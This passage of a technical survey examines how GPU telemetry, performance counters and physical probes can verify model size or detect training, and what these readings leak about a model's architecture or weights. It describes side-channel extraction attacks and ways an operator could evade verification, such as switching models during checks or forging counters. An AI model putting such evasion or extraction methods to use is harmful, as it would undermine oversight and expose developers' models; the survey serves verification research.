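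Mixture-of-experts models would be even harder to check. The eight-expert layer in the earlier example stores 68*d*² weights but uses only 20*d*² of them for each token, so counters recorded for a single token would show about 29% of the weights. A very large model of this kind could pass as one less than a third of its size, unless the verifier combined the loads from many tokens or the rule counted only the weights in use.

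Rahman and Tajdari say that Wave is 87% to 93% accurate, using 24 counters for each kernel. However, they describe it as sorting inference workloads into families, not checking a model's size, so these figures can't be used as error rates for the size check. If Rahman and Tajdari are right, the same recordings would also let a verifier tell which family a model belongs to, which is more than the verifier needs to know to check a size limit.

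### Slow profiling and untrusted readings

Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, which means a computation that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. No company would accept that slowdown all the time. They blame the tool that collects the counts, NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which is a profiler for debugging individual kernels, not for monitoring a working system.

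Wave may not need to run all the time, since each check needs only a couple of tokens. If an operator profiled one token in every 10,000, total time would rise by about 0.5% even at the highest overhead. But occasional checks work only if the operator can't run a different model during them. A thirteenfold slowdown is easy to notice, so an operator who controls the software could detect a check and switch to a permitted model until it ends. On current GPUs, privileged software on the host can also reset, forge or suppress the counters. *Leaky DNN* showed that an attacker can undo a restriction in software it controls, and a verifier who relies on the operator's software faces the same risk from the operator.

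Continuous checks would do more than occasional ones to deter a provider from passing off a small model as a large one. The provider could add useless work until the counts matched those of the large model, but doing so all the time would cost about as much as running the large model. With occasional checks, it would have to add the work only during each check.

An operator may turn on confidential computing to stop a cloud company from copying its model, but this disables the counters that Wave needs. Switching to the developer mode restores the counters but gives up that protection. With the modes that NVIDIA describes for the H100, an operator therefore cannot both hide its counters from the host and show them to a verifier. NVIDIA could in principle let approved code inside the protected region read the counters and release only the solver's answer.

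*ShadowScope* (2025) also depends on sensitive readings. It validates GPU kernels by comparing side-channel signals, including performance counters, with a reference recorded during a known good run. This comparison can reveal tampering, but closed-set identification requires the same kind of reference recordings.

### How much a size rule must disclose

If a rule limits the size of models, a verifier has to learn something about their size. This disclosure is the purpose of the rule, so no technical safeguard can remove it entirely, but the rule can control how narrow a range the verifier learns.

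A yes-or-no answer about whether a model exceeds a limit, such as 100 billion parameters, gives the verifier at most one bit of information. Repeated questions with different thresholds can reveal much more. If the verifier knows only that a model has between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, it could use four reliable answers to narrow the range to a factor of about 1.5 by setting each threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. A rule that protects operators would therefore have to fix the thresholds and limit how many the verifier may test.

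An operator that proposes its own minimum can also reveal its model's size. It will want to leave some margin below the true size, so that measurement errors don't make an honest claim look false. If operators generally claim 75% of the true size, a claim of at least 300 billion parameters suggests a model of about 400 billion, which is almost exactly what the margin was meant to hide. A regulator can avoid this by setting the same thresholds for everyone in advance. Public models don't have this problem, because a customer who pays for one already knows its architecture.

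Even an exact parameter count would leave much of the architecture unknown, but the counters Wave uses reveal much more. The repository's workflow turns the profiler's reports into tables of counts for individual kernels, which the solver reads together with a claimed size. Anyone who has the tables can run the solver with any other size, or calculate the width and number of layers directly, as in the example above. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* extends the same researchers' earlier work on CPUs and shows that raw performance events can also reveal how a model running on a GPU is arranged in memory.

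So Wave only partly preserves privacy. It counts operations and bytes, so a verifier doesn't need to see the weights, the users' prompts or the model's answers. This helps users, and operators who mainly worry that someone will steal the weights. But the paper's subtitle refers to "architecture observation", and Wave does little to keep an operator's architecture secret from a verifier who holds the tables.

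GPU designers also want counter readings, to improve performance, and *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that users share their readings with them. The paper notes that such a system has to address how accurately the counters reveal the running application, and that existing tools give users no privacy-preserving way to share the readings. A chip designer wants to know how the hardware performs across many users, so it doesn't need an exact record of any one program. A verifier checking a size limit needs an answer about one model, so it is harder to hide that model's details by averaging them with others.

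## Power and temperature readings open to any user

NVIDIA restricts performance counters to administrators, but any user can normally read a GPU's power draw and temperature. The usual tool is nvidia-smi, a command-line program that prints NVML's readings. A workload report would be more likely to contain these readings than cache traces or counters. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested how much power and temperature readings reveal about a transformer.

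Researchers read a GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second for 120 seconds, producing a trace with roughly 840 values of each. They recorded 100 traces for every model, mostly on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and started each one with the chip at 28 °C. They then trained a small neural network on 80% of the traces to identify model families or hyperparameters, and tested it on the rest.

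The attack takes place in a cloud where two customers rent separate slices of one GPU. The sensors measure the whole board, so one customer's readings would also reflect the other's work. The experiments don't fully establish this. The A40 isn't in NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, which lists the chips that support multi-instance partitioning. NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* includes a physical GPU's power and temperature among the readings available to the host, while a customer's virtual machine gets usage statistics for the GPU assigned to it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes an attack that read whole-device power from a separate partition, so the scenario is plausible on other chips. Whether one customer can see another's readings matters less for reporting, because an operator would send the verifier readings taken directly from the host.

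### A staircase in the power trace

The first experiments used encoder-decoder transformers, the original transformer design, which suits tasks such as translation. The encoder processes the whole input sentence at once. The decoder then generates the output one word at a time, adding each new word to its input before generating the next.

Chaudhuri and colleagues began with a laptop GPU and a tiny model with one encoder layer, one decoder layer, eight attention heads and a width of 512. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder generated text. They attribute the steps to the decoder's growing input, because of which each word requires more computation than the last. An image network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts.

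This explanation implies one step per word, but they also found that the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of layers. They don't explain why. A deeper model takes longer on each word, so seven readings a second may catch more of the steps. If so, the count would also depend on the speed of the GPU and the length of the sentence. An observer could not work out the number of layers from the count without first measuring similar models on the same chip.

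Current language models would probably produce a flatter staircase. They keep a KV-cache, so they process only the newest token at each step. Attention still reads a longer cache each time, but this adds little work until the text becomes long. A server also generates answers for many users at once, and their steps would overlap.

On the A40, the classifiers may not have relied on the staircase at all. Yang and colleagues found that, under most driver versions, chips of the A40's generation other than the A100 report power averaged over the past second by default. They didn't test the A40 itself, and Chaudhuri and colleagues don't state which driver or power setting they used. But if the A40 behaves like related chips, each reading was a one-second average, and the classifiers could use only the overall level of power and its slow changes. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, which samples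 once a second, would then collect much of the same information.

### Results by task

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested three groups of models: nine transformers they built themselves, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 heads; eight public language models; and eight public vision transformers, which apply the same design to images. For each group, they first had a classifier sort the traces into broad classes, then trained further classifiers to distinguish the models within a class.

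The last column of this table shows the score of an observer who ignores the trace and always gives the most common answer.

| Models | What the classifier chose | Accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine custom | Number of heads (4 options) | 100% | 44% |
| Nine custom | Number of layers, once heads are known (2 or 4 options) | 96.25–100% | 25–50% |
| Eight language | Family (4 options) | 89% | 50% |
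| Eight language | Layers within Meta's family (2 options) | 100% | 50% |
| Eight language | Heads within the T5 family (4 options) | 100% | 25% |
| Eight vision | Family (4 options) | 84.75% | 37.5% |
| Eight vision | Heads within a family (2 or 3 options) | 100% | 33–50% |

The figures for the public models are averages over five ways of dividing the traces. The best divisions reached 95% for language families and 91.25% for vision families. Always guessing the same family does so well on language models because four of the eight belong to T5, a family of text models from Google. The 96.25% for layers comes from the four custom models with 16 heads and corresponds to 77 correct answers out of 80, with 20 test traces per model.

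Chaudhuri and colleagues also ran the language models alongside other programs on the same GPU. With matrix multiplication in the background, identification of the model family held up, at an average accuracy of 89.25%. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 92% for the number of layers in Meta's models, and from 100% to 87% for the number of attention heads in T5. The paper's abstract gives 100% for hyperparameters in noisy conditions too, which presumably refers to the best runs. Accuracy fell only slightly further with three or four programs running. The classifiers also still identified most models when an image network or a vision transformer ran in the background.

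They don't say whether they retrained the classifiers on noisy traces. Retraining could matter a lot, as it did in Kim and colleagues' timing attack.

### Head count or model size

The perfect scores for the number of attention heads are the most surprising, because heads only divide up existing matrices and barely affect the amount of computation. The classifier most likely detected the size of the model, which varied with the number of heads.

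The T5 family illustrates the problem. An encoder layer of width *d* has the usual 12*d*² weights. A decoder layer has 16*d*², because its second attention block, which processes the encoder's output, adds 4*d*². An encoder layer and a decoder layer together have about 28*d*² weights. The sizes of the first three models below are calculated from this formula and exclude the vocabulary tables, and the size of the last comes from its name.

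| Model | Encoder/decoder layers | Heads | Width | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t5-small | 6/6 | 8 | 512 | 44 million |
| t5-base | 12/12 | 12 | 768 | 198 million |
| t5-large | 24/24 | 16 | 1,024 | 705 million |
| t5-3b | 24/24 | 32 | 1,024 | 3 billion |

Each model is about four times as large as the one before. Each size goes with one head count, so a classifier that could only rank the models by size would get every head count right. The last two models have the same number of layers and the same width, but they don't isolate the effect of heads. The formula gives both only 705 million weights, so t5-3b must also be larger in some dimension that Chaudhuri and colleagues don't list.

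Meta's three vision models have the same problem. Their widths are 192, 384 and 768, and they have 3, 6 and 12 heads respectively, so the width is always 64 times the number of heads. No experiment on these models alone could separate width from number of heads.

Three of the nine custom models offer a better test because they all have 12 layers but have 8, 12 or 16 heads. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues don't give their widths. Heads normally divide the width equally, and 512, the width of the first laptop model, isn't divisible by 12, so at least the 12-head model probably had a different width. A clean test would vary the number of heads while keeping the layers and width fixed. The models would then have the same number of weights and do almost the same arithmetic, so the difference in power might be too small to detect.

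The family results fit this explanation too. The classifier was less accurate at identifying a model's family, which required telling apart models of similar size, than at identifying a model within a family, where the candidates mostly differed in size. Some models in different families have the same listed dimensions. For example, t5-small and the MarianMT translation model both have six encoder and six decoder layers, eight heads and a width of 512, and Google's vit-base and Meta's deit-base match in layers, heads, width and image size. Chaudhuri and colleagues don't report which families the classifier confused, so this explanation remains a guess.

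Energon gives good evidence that power and temperature can indicate a model's size, or which of a few known models is running, but little evidence that they reveal the number of attention heads independently of size. Size alone can still be sensitive, since many developers no longer publish it.

### The claimed harm

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two ways to exploit the leak. The first is to build a substitute for the target model. They targeted a public MarianMT model that translates German into English, and gave the substitute the same number of layers and attention heads. The substitute's translations scored 93.53 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words.

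They treated the feed-forward width as unknown and tried 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which scored 93.5, 93.08 and 93.53 respectively. They conclude that an attacker who knows only part of the architecture can closely imitate the target. But a fourfold change in one of the main dimensions made almost no difference, which suggests that the score depends little on architecture. They report no results for a substitute with the wrong number of layers and heads, which would have been the obvious comparison. An attacker who had identified this model could also have downloaded it, weights included.

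The second use is to fool the target model with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. An attacker who can't examine the target can create them on a similar model and hope they also fool the target. Chaudhuri and colleagues tried this on Google's two vision transformers with two standard methods. Between 83.38% and 98.63% of the altered images fooled the target, with an average of about 94%.

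This experiment also lacks a comparison with a substitute of a different architecture. Adversarial examples often carry over between quite different networks, so it's unclear how much the leaked information helped. The success rate also depends on how strongly the attacker alters each image, which Chaudhuri and colleagues don't report. Knowing a secret architecture could well help a rival, but these two experiments don't measure how much.

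### From known models to an unreleased one

The traces for training and testing came from the same models, so Energon performs closed-set identification. A T5 classifier trained on 8, 12, 16 and 32 attention heads will give one of those answers for a model with 64. Chaudhuri and colleagues defend this approach by noting that popular public transformers share a small set of dimensions. The approach is reasonable for attacking a company that runs a public model, but it doesn't help much against a developer whose design is new.

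In *Deep Neural Exposure*, an older study of image networks, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) did test unfamiliar designs. They recorded the power draw of a desktop GPU while it ran ten well-known convolutional networks. A classifier trained on all ten identified the network in up to 83% of cases. When they trained it on seven core networks and had it match 32 variants to the right core design, it was correct 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 14%, and always answering VGG, which accounted for eight of the variants, would give about 25%. When they trained the classifier on all 32 variants, it picked the exact one 64% of the time. Power draw therefore revealed something about the broad family of unfamiliar networks, but far less than it revealed about familiar ones.

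A convincing attack on an unreleased language model would have to estimate dimensions such as layer count and width for models absent from the estimator's training data. For example, researchers could fit an estimator on models of up to 3 billion parameters and test it on a new design with 10 billion. They would also have to use decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and are the design behind most current chatbots. None of Energon's language models was decoder-only.

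The estimator would also have to work in ordinary use. Energon's GPU ran inference continuously from a fixed starting temperature, while the load on a commercial service rises and falls with demand. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't need to let the chip cool, because the same workload runs all the time. But their thermal signal came partly from how fast the chip warmed up, and a chip that has run one model for hours has stopped warming. Its temperature then depends on the cooling system as well as the model. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports the same kinds of readings, taken through nvidia-smi one to ten times a second, with peaks of 87 and 88 °C, far above Energon's starting point.

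Differences between individual chips would add error. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention only one A40. Yang and colleagues found that power readings were mostly within 5% of the true value, and that the error varied between cards but stayed proportional on each one. If two cards run the same model and both draw 250 watts, but one reads 5% high and the other 5% low, their readings differ by 25 watts. An attacker who trained on readings from one card could mistake that gap for a difference between models.

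The largest models also don't fit on one chip. Suppose an operator divides a 96-layer model among eight groups of chips, with 12 layers in each. A 48-layer model of the same width, divided among four groups, would put the same load on each chip, so the readings from one chip could look much the same for both. To distinguish them, the observer would need to know how many groups make up one copy of the model. A report covering the whole data centre might reveal that number, because chips working on the same copy tend to pause and resume together.

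In other respects, a large training run would be easier to study than Energon's models. Thousands of chips repeat the same steps for weeks, so the observer could collect far more than 100 two-minute traces and average out random sensor errors. Nobody has shown that such data would be enough to reconstruct an architecture, but Energon's limits don't show that releasing the data would be safe.

### NVIDIA's reply

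Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA. By their account, the company replied that telemetry should be off in more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and multi-instance partitioning, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. They add that NVIDIA approved publication and offered to acknowledge them on its product-security page.

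It is unclear from the reply how far NVIDIA's products enforce this. According to ACM Queue, the hardware enforces the block on performance counters described earlier, but that block doesn't cover power or temperature. NVIDIA states in its nvidia-smi manual that utilisation readings aren't available on a partitioned GPU, but it defines the power reading as the draw of the entire board.

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose that GPU makers restrict power and temperature readings to administrators and leave ordinary users with measures such as utilisation and memory use. An observer who could see the victim's share of memory use could still roughly estimate the size of the model. They also suggest that operators prepare several slightly different versions of a model and choose among them at random.

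Restricting access would keep the readings from a neighbouring customer, but it wouldn't protect the operator from a verifier who receives them under a reporting rule. If the operator instead turned telemetry off, as NVIDIA recommends for confidential computing, the verifier would lose the readings too and would have to measure the chip's power from outside.

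## Current probes and antennas near the hardware

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's software can measure a chip from outside. Current in a cable creates a magnetic field, and a working chip gives off faint radio waves. A sensor on the cable or an antenna nearby can therefore follow a computation without running any program on the machine. Researchers have used such instruments to recover far more of a model's structure than Energon did from slow power readings. Their targets were mostly image networks on consumer GPUs, but an international agreement might let inspectors install similar sensors in data centres.

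### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. A GPU runs a neural network as a series of steps, such as a convolution followed by a normalisation. It finishes each step before starting the next and is briefly almost idle in between, so the sensor's signal drops sharply between steps. The signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the values being processed.

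They reconstructed each network in three stages. First, a classifier labelled each sample with the step that was running, using the neighbouring samples as context. This gave the types and order of the layers. Next, a separate small network for each kind of setting, such as filter width, estimated its value from the length and shape of the layer's part of the signal. The estimates also used the following step, because its duration depends on the size of the layer's output.

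These estimates often contradict each other, since one layer's output has to match the next layer's input. The third stage resolves the contradictions with an integer program, which is an optimisation over whole numbers. If *e*ᵢ is the estimate of setting *i* and *x*ᵢ the final value, the program minimises

Σ (*x*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)²

while keeping neighbouring layers consistent. Suppose the estimates are 60 outputs for one layer and 66 inputs for the next. If nothing else constrains them, the program sets both to 63. A designer would more likely have chosen 64, so the program guarantees a valid network but not the right one.

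Maia and colleagues trained the system on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others, mostly random designs, with up to 514 steps each. On a Titan V GPU, the classifier labelled 96.8% of samples correctly. Always answering "convolution" would have been correct for about 75% of samples. The classifier did much worse on some short steps, with an F1 score of 0.59 for one common activation function. The estimates of convolution settings were 96% to 97% accurate.

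The reconstructed sequence of steps was exactly right for 40 of the 64 networks. The average across all 64 was 11.8 corrections per 100 steps, so the other 24 must have averaged about 31, which is poor. The attack is still open reconstruction, and it worked on much deeper networks than the earlier attacks on small devices did.

The method works best when the observer trains it on the same model of GPU. When Maia and colleagues trained it on five GPUs and tested it on a sixth, accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 93.9%. The observer must also know the input size. Their USENIX Security abstract adds the batch size, although according to the paper only the layer settings depend on it. An inspector could meet these conditions more easily than a thief by buying the same chip and reading the operator's declaration of the workload.

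Maia and colleagues also made the comparison missing from Energon's test of adversarial examples. Against ResNet-101, attacks using substitutes with a reconstructed architecture succeeded 84% to 91% of the time. The success rate was 93% with the exact architecture, 80% with ResNet-18 (a smaller public network from the same family), and 10% with a substitute based on AlexNet. Knowing the family therefore helped the attacker much more than also knowing the exact layers.

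### Radio reception through a wall

Putting a sensor on the power cable requires opening the machine. Xiao, Feng and colleagues avoided this by using an antenna in their system, ModelSpy. They describe it in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which won a best-paper award at the 2026 NDSS security symposium. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves whose strength varies with memory activity. Because each layer of the model uses memory differently, the radio signal shows the layers in sequence.

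Training such a system requires many recordings with every moment correctly labeled, and making them by radio is slow. Xiao and colleagues found that a profiler's record of memory activity has nearly the same shape as the radio signal and comes with the labels. They trained ModelSpy first on profiler records from 2,300 architectures, then on radio recordings of another 260. They tested it on 260 architectures that were in neither training set, using five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 3060 to its RTX 4060 Ti.

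ModelSpy's headline accuracy of 97.6% is the share of time steps it labelled with the right layer, not the share of architectures it recovered. Its layer sequences needed an average of 14 corrections per 100 steps, and 20 for ResNet-101. Long layers fill most of the time steps, so a system can label nearly all of the steps correctly and still miss many short layers. ModelSpy also estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly. The cable method of Maia and colleagues, adapted to the same radio signals, labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly and needed 49 corrections per 100 steps.

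The test architectures were new combinations of components found in the training data. According to Xiao and colleagues, ModelSpy can reconstruct an unseen architecture only if its layer types and settings occur in that data. It would have difficulty reconstructing a filter of even width, for example. *Cache Telepathy* had a similar limit.

ModelSpy's test set included transformers, and it estimated their settings, including width and number of attention heads, with at least 89.6% accuracy. This is better evidence than Energon's that the number of heads can leak. However, the variants of public models followed their families' design rules, so width and number of heads may still have varied together. Xiao and colleagues also show that the repeating layers of the language model Llama are visible in its radio signals, but they don't report a reconstruction.

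These overall results come from an antenna 1 metre away. Xiao and colleagues tested walls and greater distances with one GPU and 100 unseen architectures. At 5 metres, ModelSpy correctly labelled 86.7% of time steps and correctly estimated 81.7% of settings. At 7 metres, the figure for time steps fell to 42.3%. A concrete wall reduced accuracy only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.1% for time steps and from 88.4% to 85.7% for settings. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres away.

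Unfamiliar software reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more than concrete did. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on networks running in PyTorch, a common software framework, and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another common framework, it labelled only 66.9% of time steps correctly. Training on both frameworks restored the accuracy. An outsider can't train on a developer's private software, although an inspector might be able to demand a copy.

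Xiao and colleagues propose two countermeasures. An operator could jam the signal with radio noise, but the leak spans 5 to 6 gigahertz, so the noise would also disrupt Wi-Fi. The operator could instead run dummy networks on the same GPU, which slows the real one. Maia and colleagues suggest adding useless steps, or running small batches so that the signal never settles. They also ran other programs in the background, and the attack's accuracy fell below 50% once those programs took up about 45% to 50% of the GPU. An operator under inspection might not be allowed to use any of these methods, because someone hiding a training run would also use dummy work and jamming.

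### From averages to layers

These results differ from Energon's largely because of the sampling rate. Chaudhuri and colleagues read power about seven times a second, so they saw an average over many layers. The table shows how often different instruments would sample two layers from earlier examples. One is 16,384 wide and takes about 2 milliseconds to write a token, and the other is from the small test model and takes 7.5 microseconds.

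| Readings per second | Wide layer, 2 milliseconds | Small layer, 7.5 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training detector) | 1 per 500 layers | 1 per 133,000 layers |
| 7 (Energon) | 1 per 71 layers | 1 per 19,000 layers |
| 10,000 (ModelSpy, after reduction) | 20 per layer | 1 per 13 layers |
| 47,000 (cable sensor) | 94 per layer | 1 per 3 layers |
| 10 million (current probe) | 20,000 per layer | 75 per layer |

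At one reading a second, an observer can't see individual layers. At 10,000 readings a second, the observer can see the wide layer clearly and measure how long it takes and when the next one starts. This raises the grade of leakage from family or size to layer-by-layer structure. But even 47,000 readings a second are too few for the small layer. Maia and colleagues say a slower sensor would have missed short events such as activation functions. Both Maia's and Xiao's groups also ran large batches, mostly 64 images or more, which made every layer last longer.

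Training a large language model has the same effect. The formula from the first section gives the wide layer about 3.2 billion weights. Processing 8,192 tokens together requires about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations in the layer's forward pass, which would take an H100 at least 53 milliseconds, or about 7 milliseconds if eight chips shared the work. An instrument much slower than any of the probes in the table could separate layers that long, but separating the matrix multiplications inside a layer would require a faster one.

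This affects how much an inspector could protect the operator by discarding samples. With the verifier-owned probe on an H200, Gargiulo and Kulp could still detect training from one sample in 256. That leaves about 39,000 samples a second, nearly four times the sampling rate ModelSpy uses to reconstruct layers. The sampling rate alone would therefore not prevent someone from recovering the layer sequence, but nobody has shown that the H200 recordings reveal it, and a probe on a cable picks up a different signal from an antenna.

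A very detailed recording can show a language model's layers to the naked eye. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. A recording made while the model generated one token shows all 16 transformer layers in sequence, followed by the multiplication that turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

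The relative length of these parts would also hint at the model's width. A layer has about 12*d*² weights and the final multiplication has *V* × *d*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If time is proportional to the number of weights, then

layer time / final time ≈ 12*d* / *V*.

For this model, with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the ratio should be about 0.19. An observer who knew the vocabulary could calculate the width from the ratio without knowing the processor's speed. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and different number formats in the two parts would distort the result. Alhalawani and colleagues wanted to recover the text rather than the architecture. With 97.2% accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was writing, so a sensor this close would threaten users as well as the developer.

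### How far weight recovery has got

Recovering the weights requires much finer measurements, because the observer has to detect the effect of individual numbers. The usual method comes from attacks on encryption. The observer guesses a weight, predicts how many bits in the chip would flip for each of many known inputs, and compares the predictions with the measured signal, which the right guess should match best.

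Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Kraken* to Tensor Cores, the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in NVIDIA's current chips. They placed a probe almost on the surface of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics computer with exposed silicon, and took 20 billion samples a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network exactly, using inputs that were mostly zero so that only one weight at a time affected each result. They give averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 recordings for the recovery, and combining several signals from one recording reduced the number to about 10,000 in one example.

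Their results at a distance are much weaker. They pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, from 25 centimetres away and from 100 centimetres through glass. The recordings clearly show how many tokens the model generated, and that larger batches took longer. A statistical test also detected a change in the signal when they varied a single weight. This shows that the signal carries some information about the weight, but the test does not recover its value.

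Horvath and colleagues came closest to recovering weights from the language model in a test that assumed the observer already knew seven of the eight weights combined in each Tensor Core result. They ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth, using 2 million recordings from 100 centimetres, and did this once for each of three attention matrices. The true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They conclude that the leak at this distance isn't yet practical to exploit, and that extracting every layer remains a challenge even at close range. An attacker also can't directly set a language model's input numbers to zero, because the model looks them up in a fixed table.

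Better instruments might not be enough to make copying a model practical. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an observer who measures bit flips without noise. Recovering a standard encryption key took fewer than ten recordings. A working approximation of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings and one of VGG-11 took 20,000, while 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than 10 million recordings.

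Rounding makes an exact copy of a model harder to obtain. In a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running sum stands at 8, adding 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an observer can't tell which of the two the chip added. The data also become less varied in deeper layers, so the observer has fewer distinct cases to compare, and errors in early layers carry over into later ones. Qaiss and colleagues found that a model with similar accuracy is far easier to obtain than an exact copy, but the number of recordings required still grew exponentially with the number of layers.

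Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University came to a similar view in April 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He writes that side channels have leaked architectures, but that none can "scalably and predictably recover" the parameters of models with billions of weights. He thinks an attacker could more realistically learn coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, and use them to train a model that behaves like the original.

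A small set of secret weights would be a more plausible target. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. Horvath and colleagues suggest that attackers could concentrate on these added weights. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a typical LoRA addition of rank 8 has 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself. But the addition to just that one matrix still has more than 100 times as many weights as they recovered from the Jetson. On current evidence, an operator that lets inspectors install probes has much more reason to worry about exposing its model's architecture than its weights.

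### Shielding and crowded racks

Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance. It should also work against ModelSpy, because that attack depends on radio waves too. Shielding protects an operator from someone in the corridor, but not from an inspector whose sensor is already on the power cable inside the shield. The close-range attack in *Kraken* is easier to prevent. Most data-centre chips sit under a heat sink or a cooling plate, and an operator could forbid inspectors to remove it.

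Maia and colleagues found no interference between GPUs in one machine as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. A probe on the supply to a whole rack would instead measure the combined current of all the chips. If 64 chips ran the same steps in unison, their shared pattern would still be visible in the total. If they ran independently, their fluctuations would partly cancel, and each chip's fluctuations would be only about 1/√64, or an eighth, as large as the total's.

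An antenna can't isolate one cable, so it picks up signals from every GPU in range at once. Xiao and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest using several antennas to separate the signals. In large training runs, chips that process different examples with the same layers often work in unison, which would strengthen the signal, but chips that hold different layers would produce overlapping signals. The overlap would hamper weight recovery most, since Qaiss and colleagues found that even a little noise can increase the number of recordings needed a hundredfold.

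Dividing a model among many chips limits what a fast recording of one chip can reveal, just as it limits slow power readings. An inspector could correct for this if the operator declared how it had divided the model, or if every chip had a probe. Both measures would also make the check for hidden training more reliable, so an operator could not easily refuse them by arguing that they are useful only for spying.

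## Detecting training from telemetry, and what else the data shows

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier can recognise training from a chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari used the slow telemetry that NVIDIA chips already provide, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a fast current probe. Both detectors worked well on ordinary workloads, but neither study tested what else the readings reveal about the model.

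### Two training detectors

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. No run used more than eight GPUs.

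They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, the growth of memory use and the strength of any regular rhythm. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not used to build it. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Training made up 62% of the runs, so always answering "training" would have been right about 62% of the time.

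The paper presents 98.2% as a result for undisguised workloads, but the figure must include nearly all the disguised ones as well. Of the 1,404 runs, 421 were deliberately disguised, and the figure covers 1,396.

A false-positive rate of 3% is more serious in a data centre than in an experiment. If 10,000 chips were all running inference, the detector would flag about 300 of them at any moment. A verifier could require several flagged windows before raising an alarm, but this only helps if the errors are independent. If one kind of inference looks like training, the detector will keep flagging every chip that runs it.

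The detector transferred well to new kinds of GPU if it was fitted on several others. It was always more than 99% accurate when fitted on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, but it often scored below 50% on data-centre chips when fitted on a single consumer GPU.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe to a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Each model ran inference and three forms of training: updating all the weights, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update. Their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.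 The classifier relied on the signal's rhythm and mix of frequencies, since none of its 30 features depends on the signal's absolute strength.

Every recording of a training run contained at least one complete optimizer update by design. In a large training run, a five-second recording could easily miss one. The inference runs only read prompts and never generated text. This probably made them hard to distinguish from training, since reading a prompt is much like the forward pass of training, but it left out the decode phase, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time.

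Kimpson later used his own H200 recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The classifier trained only on ordinary workloads mistook 2.4% of his prompt-reading windows for training, while the one whose training data also included disguised training runs mistook 100% of them. Kimpson used the same type of chip and a similar probe, but a different model, sampling rate and set of workloads. A verifier therefore can't assume that 97% accuracy on one collection of recordings will hold for another operator's software.

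### What gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy. Training includes a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. An operator can spread this work over time but can't avoid it.

But a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and inference on three million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training on one million. Energy alone therefore can't identify training. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar problem when they tested a simpler method based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. Of 286 non-training configurations on an H100, 101 fell within the range they had measured for training. Their detector therefore also uses how readings change over time.

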